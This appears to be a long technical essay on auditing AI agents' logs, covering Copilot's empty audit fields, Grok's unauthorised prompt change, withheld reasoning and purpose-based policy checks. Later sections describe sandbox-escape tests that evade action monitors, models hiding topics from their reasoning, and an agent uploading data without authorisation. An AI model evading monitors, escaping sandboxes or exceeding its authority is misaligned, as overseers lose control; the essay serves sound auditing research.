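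Dark Reading's *How to Weaponize Microsoft Copilot for Cyberattackers* reports on a talk on 8 August 2024 by Michael Bargury, co-founder of the security company Zenity, who said that attackers could use Copilot to take data out without producing logs. Korman learned of the talk only later and thinks it described the same flaw. If so, the flaw existed for at least a year.

### An empty field or no record at all

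Published accounts differ on what was missing. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1218* and OECD's *Microsoft Copilot Flaw Enables Undetectable Access to Sensitive Files* (2025) describe access that left no audit entries. heise's *AI assistant* mentions an "empty log entry". Tony Redmond, in Office 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records*, writes that there was an audit event but it lacked the file's name. Korman says the log was empty, which could mean either that there was no entry or that the entry didn't name the file.

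The record format is more consistent with Microsoft's account. Each exchange with Copilot normally produces a record called CopilotInteraction, which holds the user, the time, the application and identifiers for the prompt and the response. The record lists files in a field named AccessedResources, which can be empty. Microsoft's *Copilot interaction events overview* includes two sample records, one from a chat in which AccessedResources contains Document1.docx with the action "Read", and one from Word in which the field is empty.

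AccessedResources had been wrongly empty before. Microsoft's *MC720180* (2024), a notice to administrators, says that Copilot's answers about meetings had produced audit records with nothing in AccessedResources, although Copilot had used the meeting's transcript. The most likely explanation of the 2025 flaw is therefore that the record existed but AccessedResources was empty, though Microsoft has not confirmed this.

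### Why leaving out a link could empty the field

The cause is also inferred. When Korman changed the instruction about the link, the file disappeared from the log. The simplest explanation is that the software around the model added a file to AccessedResources when the answer linked to it, rather than when the model received the file's text. A commenter in a Hacker News discussion copied by frontpage suggested much the same. If so, a user who could change the answer could also change what was logged.

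Korman reports that Copilot returned the file's information, including for files new to it, and Microsoft reproduced the problem, rated its severity and fixed it. Another commenter wondered whether Copilot had made up the summary without reading the file, as language models sometimes do. That is a fair question about a single answer, but this evidence suggests that Copilot did read the files.

### Who read file F in July?

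Suppose a company wants to know who read file F through Copilot in July 2025. An employee, Ben, had one exchange with Copilot, on 3 July. In run A, Ben asked for ideas for a talk and Copilot read no files. In run B, Ben asked for a summary of F without a link. Leaving out the message identifiers, which could be the same in either run, the audit log holds one row in both cases:

```
Interaction(i1, ben, "2025-07-03").
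```

The query is simple:

```
Reader(u) :- Interaction(i, u, d), InJuly(d), Accessed(i, "F").
```

The query returns no names in either run because there is no Accessed row. Under the closed-world assumption, this means that nobody read F through Copilot, which is true in run A but false in run B. SharePoint, which stores the files, writes a FileAccessed event when a user opens one directly, but Korman notes that, by design, reads through Copilot appear only as CopilotInteraction records.

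The query results can also mislead when they include a name. If Ana had asked for an ordinary summary of F that month, the query would return Ana and still omit Ben. The danger is greater when a company uses the absence of rows as evidence, for example to show a court or a health regulator that nobody opened a patient's file.

### A missing row is harder to foresee than a missing table

The Copilot query used a correct rule, and the relation it needed already existed with the right columns. The same rule should work on records made after the fix. Finding the email tool's hidden recipient, by contrast, required an operator to add a new kind of fact. In FORGE's terms, the Copilot failure was one of faithful observation.

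The gap is hard to find by studying the schema. By July 2025, Microsoft defined AccessedResources as references to all the resources that Copilot accessed for a request. Someone who checked the query against that definition would reasonably have concluded that the log contained the data to answer it. Garg and colleagues' residual policies would not have helped either, because nobody had a reason to declare this field unknown.

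The earlier gap for meetings was easier to notice because the field was empty for every question about a meeting. A count of filled fields by type of use would have been zero for meetings. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Better Copilot Audit Records and Copilot Chat Appears in Classic Outlook* (2024) describes a similar gap for video transcripts, which Microsoft was repairing at the same time. In 2025 the gap depended on how a user phrased the request. Many exchanges use no file, so the wrongly empty fields were mixed in with correctly empty ones.

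When the AccessedResources field is empty, the file's name may still be elsewhere in the record. In Microsoft's sample record from Word, the user had AboutElephants.docx open, and its address is in Contexts, a field that describes where the user was. An auditor who wants every document involved in an exchange should search both fields, and overlooking Contexts would be a fault in the query. Contexts would not have helped with run B if Ben was using the general chat, which doesn't require an open document. The field also shows only that a document was open, not that Copilot read it.

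### Writing the record when the text is handed over

The most direct remedy is for the service that supplies a file's text to log each time it does this, so that the wording of the prompt has no effect on the log. Each entry should include the file, the time, the user and the identifier of the exchange. Microsoft (2024) said in a question-and-answer session for customers that it attributes the resources Copilot accesses to the user. Without the exchange identifier, an auditor could not tell files the user had opened from files Copilot had read.

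The file store may be the wrong place to log these reads. Several people in the Hacker News discussion believe that Copilot answers from a search index, which keeps its own copy of the documents' text. Microsoft has not confirmed that this played a part. If it did, Copilot would not have read the file store when Ben asked for the summary, and the index would have to write the audit record.

Logging at the index could produce too many records. One commenter asked what should happen when a search for the company's name matches a million documents. Recording only the documents whose text reaches the model would keep the number manageable and still cover everything that could affect the answer. Healthcare software already faces a similar problem, and another commenter quotes an audit standard that calls for one record for each patient in a set of search results.

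### Comparing two logs

A second log also makes it possible to check the first. Suppose the index writes Served(i, f) whenever it passes text from file f into exchange i. Two rules compare this with the audit log:

```
Gap(i, f)   :- Served(i, f), not Accessed(i, f).
Extra(i, f) :- Accessed(i, f), not Served(i, f).
```

In run B, the first rule derives Gap(i1, "F"). The second rule finds audit log entries with no matching read. Such an entry may mean that Copilot linked to a file without using its text, or that the index failed to write a row.

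Comparing the two logs can reveal a read only if at least one of them recorded it, so it matters whether they fail for the same reasons. If one log misses 1% of reads, the other misses 2%, and the failures are independent, 0.02% of reads will be missing from both. If the failures share a cause, that figure could be as high as 1%. For example, if both logs got their file names from the links in the answer, they would match even though both omitted F.

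Besides the audit log, Microsoft keeps compliance records of each exchange in the user's mailbox and provides an interface called aiInteractionHistory. After the fix, Redmond examined a compliance record and found a list of the files Copilot had consulted. The list was apparently a recent addition. It is not public whether it comes from the same code as AccessedResources, so agreement between the two would be only weak evidence that both are complete.

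### Test reads that must appear in the log

A customer who cannot change Microsoft's services can use neither remedy, but can make Copilot read a known file and check that the log names it. Suppose a test account asks for a summary of file T in exchange i2. If Copilot returns a detail found only in T, the correct log must contain Accessed(i2, "T"). An empty field is then a logging failure, because the customer knows from Copilot's answer that it read T.

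Redmond tested the fix by asking Copilot to find and summarise a recent document without linking to it or listing it as a reference. The audit records named the files that Copilot had reviewed. This is a good result, but it comes from a single run of one prompt.

Datadog Security Labs' *Uncovering agent logging gaps in Copilot Studio* (2026) shows why such tests need repeating. Copilot Studio is Microsoft's product for building agents, and its audit log should record changes to them. In August 2025, Datadog's researchers created an agent, changed its settings, shared it and published it, then waited 24 hours for late entries. The log still had no record at all of four kinds of event listed in Microsoft's documentation, including removing an agent's login requirement and turning off its detailed logging.

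All four kinds appeared when the researchers tested again in October, after Microsoft's repair. By 13 November, two were missing again, so a single test in October would have missed the problem. One of the two reappeared some of the time in January 2026, and in March Microsoft said its engineers could not reproduce the problem.

An intermittent gap takes many tests to find. If a share q of reads leaves no row, and the tests are independent and resemble ordinary use, the chance that n tests reveal the gap is

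1 − (1 − q)ⁿ.

If each test has a 2% chance of exposing the gap, a hundred tests have about an 87% chance of finding it. But if the gap appears only when the user asks for no link, and no test includes that request, running more of the same tests will not help. The test prompts should therefore vary the things a user can control, such as links, quotations, answer length and the application.

*Troubleshoot Missing AI Prompts in Purview Activity Explorer* (Bertram, 2026), a guide for administrators, starts with a small check: sending one harmless prompt from a test user and confirming that it left a record. Running the same check on a schedule, with a few different prompt wordings, would also test whether the records include file names.

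### What an auditor can recover from before the fix

heise concludes that nobody can trace the unlogged reads any more. That is probably right for the audit log alone, since nothing in Korman's account suggests that Microsoft went back and filled in old records. Other stores may still hold some of the answer.

The best evidence is the text of the conversations. The audit log has only message identifiers, but Microsoft directs administrators to its Content Search tool for the prompts, and the aiInteractionHistory interface returns message text. An auditor can search for exchanges that mention F, ask for no link, or repeat details found only in F. In run B, Ben's prompt would show what he asked for, and the response would probably show whether Copilot had used the file. This works only if the company still has the messages, and a vague prompt with a loosely worded answer may match several documents.

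In January 2024, a Microsoft employee told customers that the company's eDiscovery tools, which collect evidence for legal cases, show which resources each interaction used (Microsoft, 2024). If they also did this for answers without links, they might supply the missing file names directly. An auditor could check this by looking up an old exchange known to have used a file.

Where the text is gone, the auditor can still narrow down who might have read F. Copilot can reach only what the signed-in user may open, so a possible reader must have had permission to open F at the time and must have used Copilot in July:

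```
PossibleReader(u) :- Interaction(i, u, d), InJuly(d), MayOpen(u, "F").
```

Exchanges with a non-empty AccessedResources field should be checked too, because an answer that linked to one file and used another without linking to it might have left a record naming only the first. No source rules this out. The period to check is also longer than Korman's dates suggest. It should run to 17 August, because nobody outside Microsoft knows what changed on 10 July, and start no later than Bargury's talk in August 2024. This may leave one or two names to ask about if only five people could open the file, but for the staff handbook it leaves nearly everyone who used Copilot.

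## A system prompt changed without notice: Grok in May 2025

Copilot's audit log sometimes left out files that the model had read. Many traces also leave out the system prompt, which a model reads every time it runs. An auditor can then see what an agent did, but not its operator's instructions.

On 14 May 2025, users of the social network X noticed that Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, kept bringing up the unfounded claim of a "white genocide" in South Africa. Anyone on X can mention Grok in a post and get a public reply. That day, Grok answered questions about baseball, video games and the renaming of a streaming service, then went on to discuss the claim. Newsday (2025) reports that the computer scientist Jen Golbeck sent Grok a photo from a dog show with the question "is this true?" and got a reply on the same subject. These replies stopped within hours, and many were deleted.

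xAI gave its explanation late on Thursday, in a statement that VentureBeat reprinted. According to xAI, someone made "an unauthorized modification" to the reply bot's prompt at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May. The change directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, and whoever made it had bypassed the company's review process. xAI did not name the person or disclose the altered text.

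### Three possible causes of the same replies

Until the statement came out, the public had plenty of odd replies and no prompt. At least three different histories could have produced them:

- **A changed prompt.** Someone could have added an instruction about South Africa.
- **A changed model.** In 2024, Anthropic released Golden Gate Claude, a version of its chatbot in which it had amplified the model's internal representation of the Golden Gate Bridge. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* recalls that it brought up the bridge even when asked how to spend ten dollars.
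- **Text from outside.** Grok can also read what X users write. In August 2026, users apparently got it to post offensive messages by asking it to repeat text from their own profiles, according to IBTimes UK (2026).

The pattern across many replies made a changed prompt the most likely cause. Golbeck argued that a chatbot's answers normally vary, while these made nearly the same points to everyone, so someone had probably "hard-coded" them. Text in one user's profile would not explain replies to so many others. Platformer reports that two computer scientists who spoke to the news site 404 Media also suspected the prompt, because editing it is the quickest way to alter a bot's output. But a hasty change to the model, or an outside text that the software inserted into every conversation, could have had the same effect. Writing on Thursday morning, Nolan and Smith (2025) still called the cause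 unclear in *Elon Musk's AI says it was 'instructed by my creators at xAI'*.

In a reply that same week, Grok questioned the historical consensus on the Holocaust death toll. The Decoder (2025) noted that xAI had not said whether the altered prompt was responsible. NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025), published two months later, treats this reply and the South Africa posts as one incident with one cause. If xAI kept the prompt used for each reply, it could check whether this reply was generated with the altered prompt. It would still need repeated runs, as with non-interference, to find out whether the alteration caused the reply.

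### Asking Grok for its instructions

Several people asked Grok what had happened. It told Nolan and Smith that xAI had "explicitly directed" it to accept the genocide claim as real. That broadly matches xAI's later statement but fits Grok's posts poorly. In the reply about the streaming service, Grok had written that courts and experts attribute the attacks to general crime, and that it was sceptical of both sides. Grok may have followed only part of the instruction, or made up details of its explanation. It also gave the social scientist Zeynep Tufekci what it presented as the text of the change, but Platformer warns against trusting this because chatbots often invent things. After xAI's statement, Grok blamed "some rogue employee", an explanation it could have taken from the statement.

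A model can also produce a real prompt that is not its own. In July 2025, a user got Grok 4 Heavy, a more expensive version of Grok, to print what looked like its system prompt. Willison points out in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt* that the model may have found the ordinary Grok 4's prompt through searches.

An earlier incident had been much easier to explain because users could read the system prompt and didn't have to infer the cause from Grok's replies. In February 2025, X users found a line in the prompt telling Grok to ignore sources that accuse Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. xAI cofounder Igor Babuschkin confirmed that an employee had added the line without asking anyone (Fortune, 2025).

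### What became of xAI's remedies

xAI announced three remedies in May. It would publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a site where developers share code. It would add checks so that employees could not change the prompt without review. And a team would watch around the clock for bad replies that automated systems missed.

xAI began publishing Grok's system prompts at once, but the published history proved incomplete in July, when Grok posted antisemitic messages. xAI traced them to a code update on 7 July that had mixed outdated instructions into Grok's input, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025). One of the lines that xAI blamed told Grok that it was not afraid to offend "people who are politically correct". Willison reports that this line was missing from the published history, so even someone who had read every prompt on GitHub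 would not have known about it.

Musk also offered other explanations, writing on 9 July that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts" and complaining on 12 July of "too much garbage" in the underlying model (quoted in Maginative, 2025). All of these could be partly true. The outdated instructions may have brought out a tendency the model already had, which users may then have exploited.

Publication worked better the following week, when Willison (2025) could link on 15 July to the exact edits xAI had made in response to further problems. One new line required Grok's answers to come from "independent analysis" and not from the stated beliefs of Musk or xAI. In November, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025) found that xAI was regularly publishing its prompts. Of the eight AI companies it compared, only xAI and Anthropic published any prompts for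 their leading systems.

xAI seems to have since stopped publishing Grok's prompts. According to its GitHub page, xAI last updated the collection of prompts on 18 November 2025, but was still updating other projects on 10 September 2026. In April 2026, Willison (2026) called Anthropic the only major lab that publishes the prompts of its chat systems. Grok's prompts could have stayed unchanged for those ten months, but that seems unlikely.

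There is less evidence about the other two remedies. The July update was live for 16 hours before xAI disabled the bot, so the monitoring team, if it was working by then, did not stop the problem quickly. A review of edits to the prompt files might not have caught a change in the code that assembles the prompt.

### The same refund under two prompts

For an agent with tools, the missing prompt affects the judgement of actions as well as words. Take the shop's refund agent again, and suppose that managers approve refunds through a tool that writes to the trace. A customer makes a request, and the trace holds these rows:

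```
Message(m1, customer, "Please refund 80 on order o7").
ToolCall(c1, refund, "order=o7, amount=80").
ToolResult(r1, c1, "ok").
Message(m2, agent, "I have refunded 80").
```

In run A, the system prompt allowed the agent to refund up to 100 without approval. In run B, the prompt required a manager's approval for refunds above 50, and the agent overlooked this. If the policy is that the agent must follow its operator's instructions, run A complies with it and run B violates it. Both runs have the same trace, so any rule that checks only the trace misclassifies one of them.

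If the shop requires approval for every refund above 50, whatever the prompt says, the four rows are enough to show that both runs are violations. A rule that misses them is badly written. The prompt still helps explain what went wrong. In run A the operator gave the agent the wrong limit, and in run B the agent disregarded the correct limit.

To check the first policy, the trace needs a fact that links the call to the prompt, and someone has to translate the prompt's wording into a form that a rule can use. For run B, this could be:

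```
UsedPrompt(c1, p2).
ApprovalAbove(p2, 50).

Deny(c) :- Refund(c, a), UsedPrompt(c, p), ApprovalAbove(p, n),
           a > n, not HasApproval(c).
```

Run A would have UsedPrompt(c1, p1) and ApprovalAbove(p1, 100) instead, and the rule would derive no denial. A number is easy to translate this way, but an instruction such as "be generous with loyal customers" is much harder, because two careful readers might disagree about the same refund even after reading the full prompt.

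### Violations that depend on instructions

The refund in run B breaks an operator's rule. Other operator rules might forbid the agent from promising delivery dates or require it to tell customers they are talking to a machine. A trace that contains the conversation shows whether the agent promised a date, but not whether it was allowed to.

An agent can also exceed the authority it was given. For example, cancelling a customer's subscription is within its authority if the operator told it to manage subscriptions, but not if the operator told it only to answer questions about them. Having a cancellation tool doesn't show that the agent was allowed to use it, because developers often give an agent more tools than a task needs. The user's messages or the company's access settings may also grant or limit authority, so an auditor needs those records too.

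Unapproved changes to the prompt are different because the agent may do exactly as it was told. In May, Grok seems to have largely followed the altered prompt. The violation was the employee's, and a check of Grok's obedience would have found little wrong. Even the full text of the prompt is not enough here, since a reviewed edit and an unreviewed edit with the same wording give the model the same input. The auditor also needs a list of approved versions, as for the email tool's code:

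```
Unapproved(c) :- UsedPrompt(c, p), not ApprovedVersion(p).
```

This rule would also catch some changes an agent causes itself, for instance by writing a new instruction into a file that the harness loads into later prompts.

### Why each model call needs its own record

Saving the system prompt once, at the start of a run, can miss later changes to the model's instructions, because the harness assembles them from several sources for each call. It may add tool descriptions, a memory file with notes from earlier sessions, and reminders inserted partway through the conversation. If a reminder at step 12 lowers the approval limit from 100 to 50, the prompt saved at step 1 gives the wrong limit for a refund at step 15.

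The files xAI published are mostly templates written in Jinja, a language for texts with gaps that a program fills in later. The templates don't show what filled those gaps. Anthropic's published prompts leave out the tool descriptions, according to a finding by Willison that the Future of Life Institute cites. Those descriptions can contain instructions of their own, such as "use this tool without asking the user".

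The safest place to record the text is therefore the last point before the harness sends it to the model. A copy made there in July would have included the outdated instructions that the faulty code had mixed in. The recorder has to save the whole input, because OpenTelemetry's optional field for system instructions excludes system instructions placed in the conversation, and tool descriptions go in a separate field.

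Even this copy can be incomplete if another company runs the model. The prompts that xAI published included prefixes that it adds before the input when developers use Grok through its API. A developer who builds an agent on Grok could save every word they send and still not have the prefix. Only xAI could record it or tell the developer which version it had used.

### Full text, hashes and change logs

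The simplest method is to store the full text of the system prompt with each call. An auditor can then see what the model received without reconstructing it, but the stored text doesn't show who wrote the prompt or whether anyone approved it.

A second method stores only a hash of the text with each call and keeps one copy of each distinct text in a separate version store, where the auditor can look it up by its hash. If the store has no matching text, the auditor knows that the model received something unfamiliar but can't read it. A date or a customer's name in the prompt would change the hash of the whole text on almost every call. The harness can avoid this by separately hashing the operator's instructions, each tool description, the memory file and each reminder. It must also record their order.

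A signed change log records the time, hash, author and reviewer of each new version in an entry. A digital signature, which only the holder of a secret key can produce, protects the entry against later alteration. If each entry also includes the hash of the previous one, nobody can remove an entry from the middle unnoticed.

| Question | Full text per call | Hash per call, with version store | Signed change log alone |
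|---|---|---|---|
| What did the model receive in this call? | Yes | Yes, if the store has the text | Only a guess from the time |
| Did the prompt change between two calls? | Yes | Yes | Only if someone logged the change |
| Who changed it, and who approved it? | No | No | Yes, for logged changes |
| Did an unapproved version reach the model? | Only with a list of approved versions | Only with a list of approved versions | No |

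The change log alone would be weakest in a case like Grok's in May, because an employee who bypasses the review may bypass the log too. Matching calls to versions by time is also unreliable, because a new prompt may reach some servers minutes before others, and a company may test two versions at once.

The dates in a version history can also be invented. Willison (2026) put Anthropic's published prompts into a history in Git, a standard tool for tracking changes to files, and gave the entries made-up dates so that readers could browse them in order. This was not deceptive, but it shows that an ordinary Git date does not prove when a prompt was in use.

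A good arrangement combines a hash of the system prompt for each call with a version store and a signed log of approvals. The hashes show which prompts the model received, and the log shows which of them somebody had approved. The rule for Unapproved compares the two. The arrangement still relies on the harness to compute the hash from the text it sends, and an employee who controls the harness could make it record an old hash instead.

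### Reasons for leaving prompts out

The easiest objection to answer is that logging system prompts takes too much space. Platformer mentions a 17,000-word system prompt for Claude, or roughly 100 kilobytes of text. An agent that saved this prompt with each of 50 model calls would store about 5 megabytes per run. Saving a 32-byte hash with each call instead would take 1.6 kilobytes per run, plus one copy of the prompt that all runs can share.

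Companies may also want to keep their prompts from competitors and attackers, but they can keep a record without publishing the text. A company could give an outside auditor only a hash of the prompt at the time of the run. If a dispute arose later, the company could show the auditor the text, and the auditor could confirm that it matched the hash. Outsiders who know most of the prompt could try every plausible approval limit until the hash matches. Adding a secret random value to the text before hashing prevents this.

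The EU's code of practice for AI asks signatories to include the system prompt in a report on each model, according to the Future of Life Institute. That would help show what the developer intended, but one prompt per model cannot establish what a particular agent received in a particular call.

Personal data is the hardest of these problems. A memory file may hold a customer's address or medical history, and the company may have to delete it after a while. Storing the parts separately lets the company keep the operator's instructions for years and the memory file for a few weeks. After the deletion, an auditor can still use the hash to tell whether two calls used the same memory file, but can't read what was in it. This wouldn't affect an audit of the refund, because the approval limit is in the operator's instructions. But if the agent had acted on a note in the memory file, such as "this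 customer's refunds are pre-approved", the auditor could no longer check whether the note existed.

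## Reasoning that is withheld from the trace or never written down

A stored system prompt shows an agent's instructions, but an agent can take the same action under the same instructions for different reasons. Suppose the shop's agent may open a customer's purchase history only to deal with that customer's complaint, and never to choose products to advertise. A customer writes in, and the trace holds these rows:

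```
Message(m1, customer, "My kettle arrived broken").
ToolCall(c1, get_history, "customer=ana").
ToolResult(r1, c1, "order=o9, kettle, 3 May").
Message(m2, agent, "Sorry! Shall I send a new kettle?").
```

In run A, the agent opened the history to find the order. In run B, it opened the history to look for something to advertise, found nothing suitable, and went back to the complaint. Only run B breaks the rule, but both runs produce these same four rows.

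Many current models write out their reasoning, called the chain of thought, before they act. With this text, a reader might have been able to tell the two runs apart. It can be missing from a trace because the model's provider withholds it, the harness discards it, or the model never wrote it.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI return

Anthropic's models put their reasoning in "thinking" blocks, separate from the answer. According to Anthropic's developer documentation, *Thinking*, no setting returns the raw text. A developer can request a summary, which a different model writes. On newer models, such as Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.2, the block's text field is empty unless the developer requests one. Each block also has a signature, an encrypted copy of the full reasoning. The harness sends the signature back with later requests, and Anthropic's server decrypts it so the model can continue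 from its earlier reasoning.

If the harness stored everything it received, the kettle trace would gain one row:

```
Thinking(t1, c1, "", "x7Qa...").
```

McCanna, in *The text in Claude Code’s “Extended Thinking” output is not authentic*, describes opening Claude Code's session logs and finding a 600-character signature and no text. An auditor could see from such a log that the model reasoned before the call, but not what it wrote.

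According to OpenAI's developer guide, its API similarly withholds the reasoning text and returns only the number of reasoning tokens, which may range from a few hundred to tens of thousands. When OpenAI doesn't store the conversation, the response also includes an encrypted copy of the reasoning for the developer to send back later.

Both companies give safety as a reason. Anthropic writes that summaries prevent misuse, and OpenAI's *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API*, which covers the older models o3 and o4-mini, says that users see only summaries "for safety". Developers can't always get the reasoning by asking the model to include it in its answer, because on several current Claude models such a request may end in a refusal.

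Anthropic states that its summaries preserve the key ideas. But a passing thought about selling Ana a toaster is hardly a key idea in a conversation about a broken kettle, so a fair summary could leave it out. A chain of thought that included the toaster and one that didn't would then produce the same summary. OpenAI's o3 sometimes returned no summary at all. In the forum thread *O3 model in API often omits reasoning summary despite reasoning.summary*, a reply apparently from OpenAI's staff called this expected behaviour, particularly when the request included tools, as requests from agents nearly always do.

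### When the harness discards the reasoning

Even when the provider returns the reasoning text, the trace format may have no field for it, as with AgentLTL's tuple. An operator can fix this by adding one.

A harness may also remove reasoning during a conversation. Anthropic requires the harness to return thinking blocks unchanged while an agent is using tools. At other times, developers may leave out the blocks from earlier turns or let the API strip them, according to AWS's *Thinking encryption*, which covers Claude on Amazon's cloud service. The conversation still works without those blocks, but a harness that builds its trace from the final state of the conversation would lose them, including the encrypted copies. It should therefore save each response as it arrives.

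### When the model writes nothing

When Claude skips thinking on a simple request, the response contains no thinking block. On models that let a developer force a tool call, the forced response also starts with the call.

An auditor who finds no reasoning in a trace therefore needs to know whether there was any to begin with. Token counts help here. If the model spent 900 tokens on reasoning and the trace has no text, somebody withheld it or threw it away. A count of zero means that the model wrote none. The rule is

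```
MissingText(c) :- ReasoningTokens(c, n), n > 0, not ReasoningText(c).
```

A zero count doesn't mean the action had no reason behind it. Models can do a good deal of reasoning in their internal activations, and they are getting better at it. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, reported tests of this with mathematics problems in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). According to 凤凰网科技's Chinese news report *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong contest student about 40 minutes, without writing any working. The best earlier model reached problems of about 6 minutes.

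OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reports that models reason better without writing their reasoning down when their base model has lower perplexity, meaning it predicts text more accurately. Some architecture changes also improve this ability. Lower perplexity is a basic aim of training, so the ability will probably keep growing.

Mathematics contests differ greatly from customer service, and the minutes measure only how hard the problems are. But deciding to look for a product to advertise takes far less reasoning than a 40-minute problem, so the agent in run B may not have needed to write anything down.

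### Rules about acts and rules about reasons

Most of the policies in the earlier cases are about acts, so a refund over the limit or an email to a stranger breaks the rule whatever the agent's reason. Bühler and colleagues recount an incident that OpenAI disclosed in September 2026. An agent already had the data it needed on the local machine, but it uploaded the data to a public text-sharing site without authorisation because its browser tool needed a web address to cite. The upload was a violation regardless of the reason, but knowing the reason helps with the fix, since a tool that could cite local files would have made the upload unnecessary.

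Other policies turn on the reason itself, and these often have a neighbour that doesn't:

| Depends on the reason | Depends on the act |
|---|---|
| Do not use purchase histories for advertising | Do not open purchase histories |
| Do not reject applicants because of their age | Do not give the agent the applicant's date of birth |
| Do not knowingly misreport test results | Reported results must match the tool's output |

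Garg and colleagues would class the statements on the left as subjective, so a log leaves their truth unknown. The rules on the right depend only on ordinary facts. If an agent writes that all tests passed when the tool returned two failures, the trace contains both the claim and the result that contradicts it, but it may not show whether the agent lied or overlooked two lines in a long output.

A company that only wants accurate reports should therefore leave out the word "knowingly", because the word makes the policy harder to check for no benefit. The kettle policy is different because a ban on opening purchase histories, though easy to enforce, would also stop the agent in run A from finding the order. And removing the date of birth from a job application doesn't hide the applicant's age if the application still shows that they finished school in 1983.

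### Comparing the actions with the permitted purpose

An auditor can sometimes prove that someone acted for a forbidden purpose without any reasoning text. *On the Semantics of Purpose Requirements in Privacy Policies* (Tschantz, Datta and Wing, 2011) shows how this works for people who handle medical and other private records. Under its definition, an action is for a purpose if the person chose it while planning to achieve that purpose. The auditor can't observe the planning, but can calculate what a good plan for the permitted purpose would look like.

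In their example, a hospital physician also owns a private practice with a special test for X-rays. The physician is allowed to send a patient's record there for treatment, but not for profit. The auditor models the situation as a Markov decision process, which lists the possible states, the actions available in each, the probability of each outcome and a score for how well each action serves the purpose.

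1. The physician takes an X-ray. With probability 0.9 it is clear enough for a diagnosis. With probability 0.1 it needs the special test, which succeeds with probability 0.8.
2. A diagnosis scores 12. Each step of delay multiplies the score by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1.
3. If the X-ray is clear, diagnosing at once is worth 12γ and sending the record first is worth 12γ². With γ = 0.9, that is 10.8 against 9.72, so no best plan for treatment sends a clear X-ray.
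4. If the X-ray is unclear, every best plan sends it.

The auditor also discards plans with redundant actions, which are those the plan could omit without losing any of the result. An action can be unnecessary without being redundant. If either of two specialists could make the diagnosis, neither referral is necessary, but the one the physician makes is still for treatment.

Write behv*(p) for everything that a person following a best, non-redundant plan for purpose p might do, and log⁻¹(ℓ) for everything that could have left the log ℓ. The test is whether

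log⁻¹(ℓ) ∩ behv*(p) = ∅.

| Rule | Sets do not overlap | Sets overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Only for treatment (p = treatment) | Violation | Undecided |
| Not for profit (p = profit) | Compliance | Undecided |

If the log shows that the physician sent a clear X-ray, it proves a violation of the first rule. If the X-ray was unclear, the referral is consistent with treatment but also makes money for the practice, so the physician has what Tschantz and colleagues call "tenable deniability". They consider it practically impossible to prove that someone obeyed an only-for rule, because the person's actions are nearly always consistent with some other purpose too.

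They go slightly too far in saying that the same plan is best for both purposes. By their own numbers, a physician who cared only about profit would also refer the clear X-rays. Any one referral of an unclear X-ray might not reveal that motive, but the physician would reveal it by referring the next clear one.

The kettle trace falls in the undecided column. Ana's message has no order number, so a good plan would include opening the history whether the goal was to handle her complaint or to find something to advertise. If Ana had given the number and the agent had been able to look up single orders, opening the whole history would have been unnecessary for the complaint, and the comparison would have shown a violation.

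The comparison also depends on how much the log records. If the trace omitted the text of Ana's message, log⁻¹(ℓ) would include runs with an order number and runs without one. One of the runs without an order number fits the permitted purpose, so the auditor could no longer prove a violation.

A more serious difficulty is that Tschantz and colleagues assume that the person plans rationally, whereas language-model agents often take steps that serve no purpose, as AgentSpy's records of successful runs showed. An agent that opened the history out of clumsiness would look just like one that was searching for products to advertise. A redundant step is a good reason to investigate, but it doesn't prove a forbidden purpose.

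### How much reasoning text adds to a monitor

Bühler and colleagues print one run of the bibliography task step by step. In that run, the agent correctly identified three references as invented, although its outside lookups had confirmed nothing. According to its recorded thoughts, it did so because the three entries had odd prefixes in their DOIs, the identifiers that publishers give to articles. Without the thoughts, the log would contain some inconclusive searches followed by the right answer, and an auditor would have to work out how the agent reached it.

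Properly measuring the benefit of reading the reasoning would require running the same monitor on the same runs with and without it. In AISI's technical report *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) note that monitors may read an agent's actions, its chain of thought or both. AISI's sandbox experiment covers monitoring of actions alone.

In that experiment, researchers told models to break out of a simulated sandbox while a monitor watched their actions. 凤凰网科技 reports that in the weakest sandbox, Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without triggering an alarm in 45% of the runs in which it tried. The figure for earlier models was below 15%. Mythos 5.2 refused in 64% of its runs, so it escaped undetected in about 16% of all runs. AISI used a pre-release version with its safeguards off, and the monitor caught nearly every escape that required the most complicated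 actions.

These figures show that a monitor that sees only actions misses more than it used to, at least in a weak sandbox. They don't show how many of the escapes the chain of thought would have revealed. Some of the evidence may have been missing from it, because AISI also found that recent models are better at leaving a specified topic out of their reasoning when told to. The models still struggle to do this over tens of thousands of words, and AISI has no figures on how often they do it in ordinary use. OpenAI found that reinforcement learning and training on model-written data can both strengthen this ability. OpenAI calls its measures imperfect proxies for monitorability, but expects chains of thought to become less useful to monitors as models grow more capable.

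Adding a column to a trace can't lower the ceiling on balanced accuracy, because a monitor could always ignore the column, but actual monitors don't always ignore what they should. A monitor that reads an innocent explanation and then pays less attention to the actions may do worse than it would without the explanation. Brodsky (2026), in *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch*, reports on research in which monitoring could fail when the reasoning was the main clue that something had gone wrong.

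Training might make the chain of thought more informative. Because a chain of thought may lack the information a monitor needs, *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) trains models to include as much information about their output in it as possible. This restored much of what monitors had lost on models whose reasoning the researchers had deliberately made less readable. It also helped on ordinary models across three benchmarks. So the trend that AISI and OpenAI describe is not inevitable, although AISI sees no sign that it will reverse by itself.

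### Whether the written reason is the real one

Even if the harness had stored the sentence "I need the order number, so I'll open the history" from run A, it might not establish why the agent opened the history. The model learned to write such text because doing so helped it produce good answers, and nothing guarantees that the text mentions every influence on the action.

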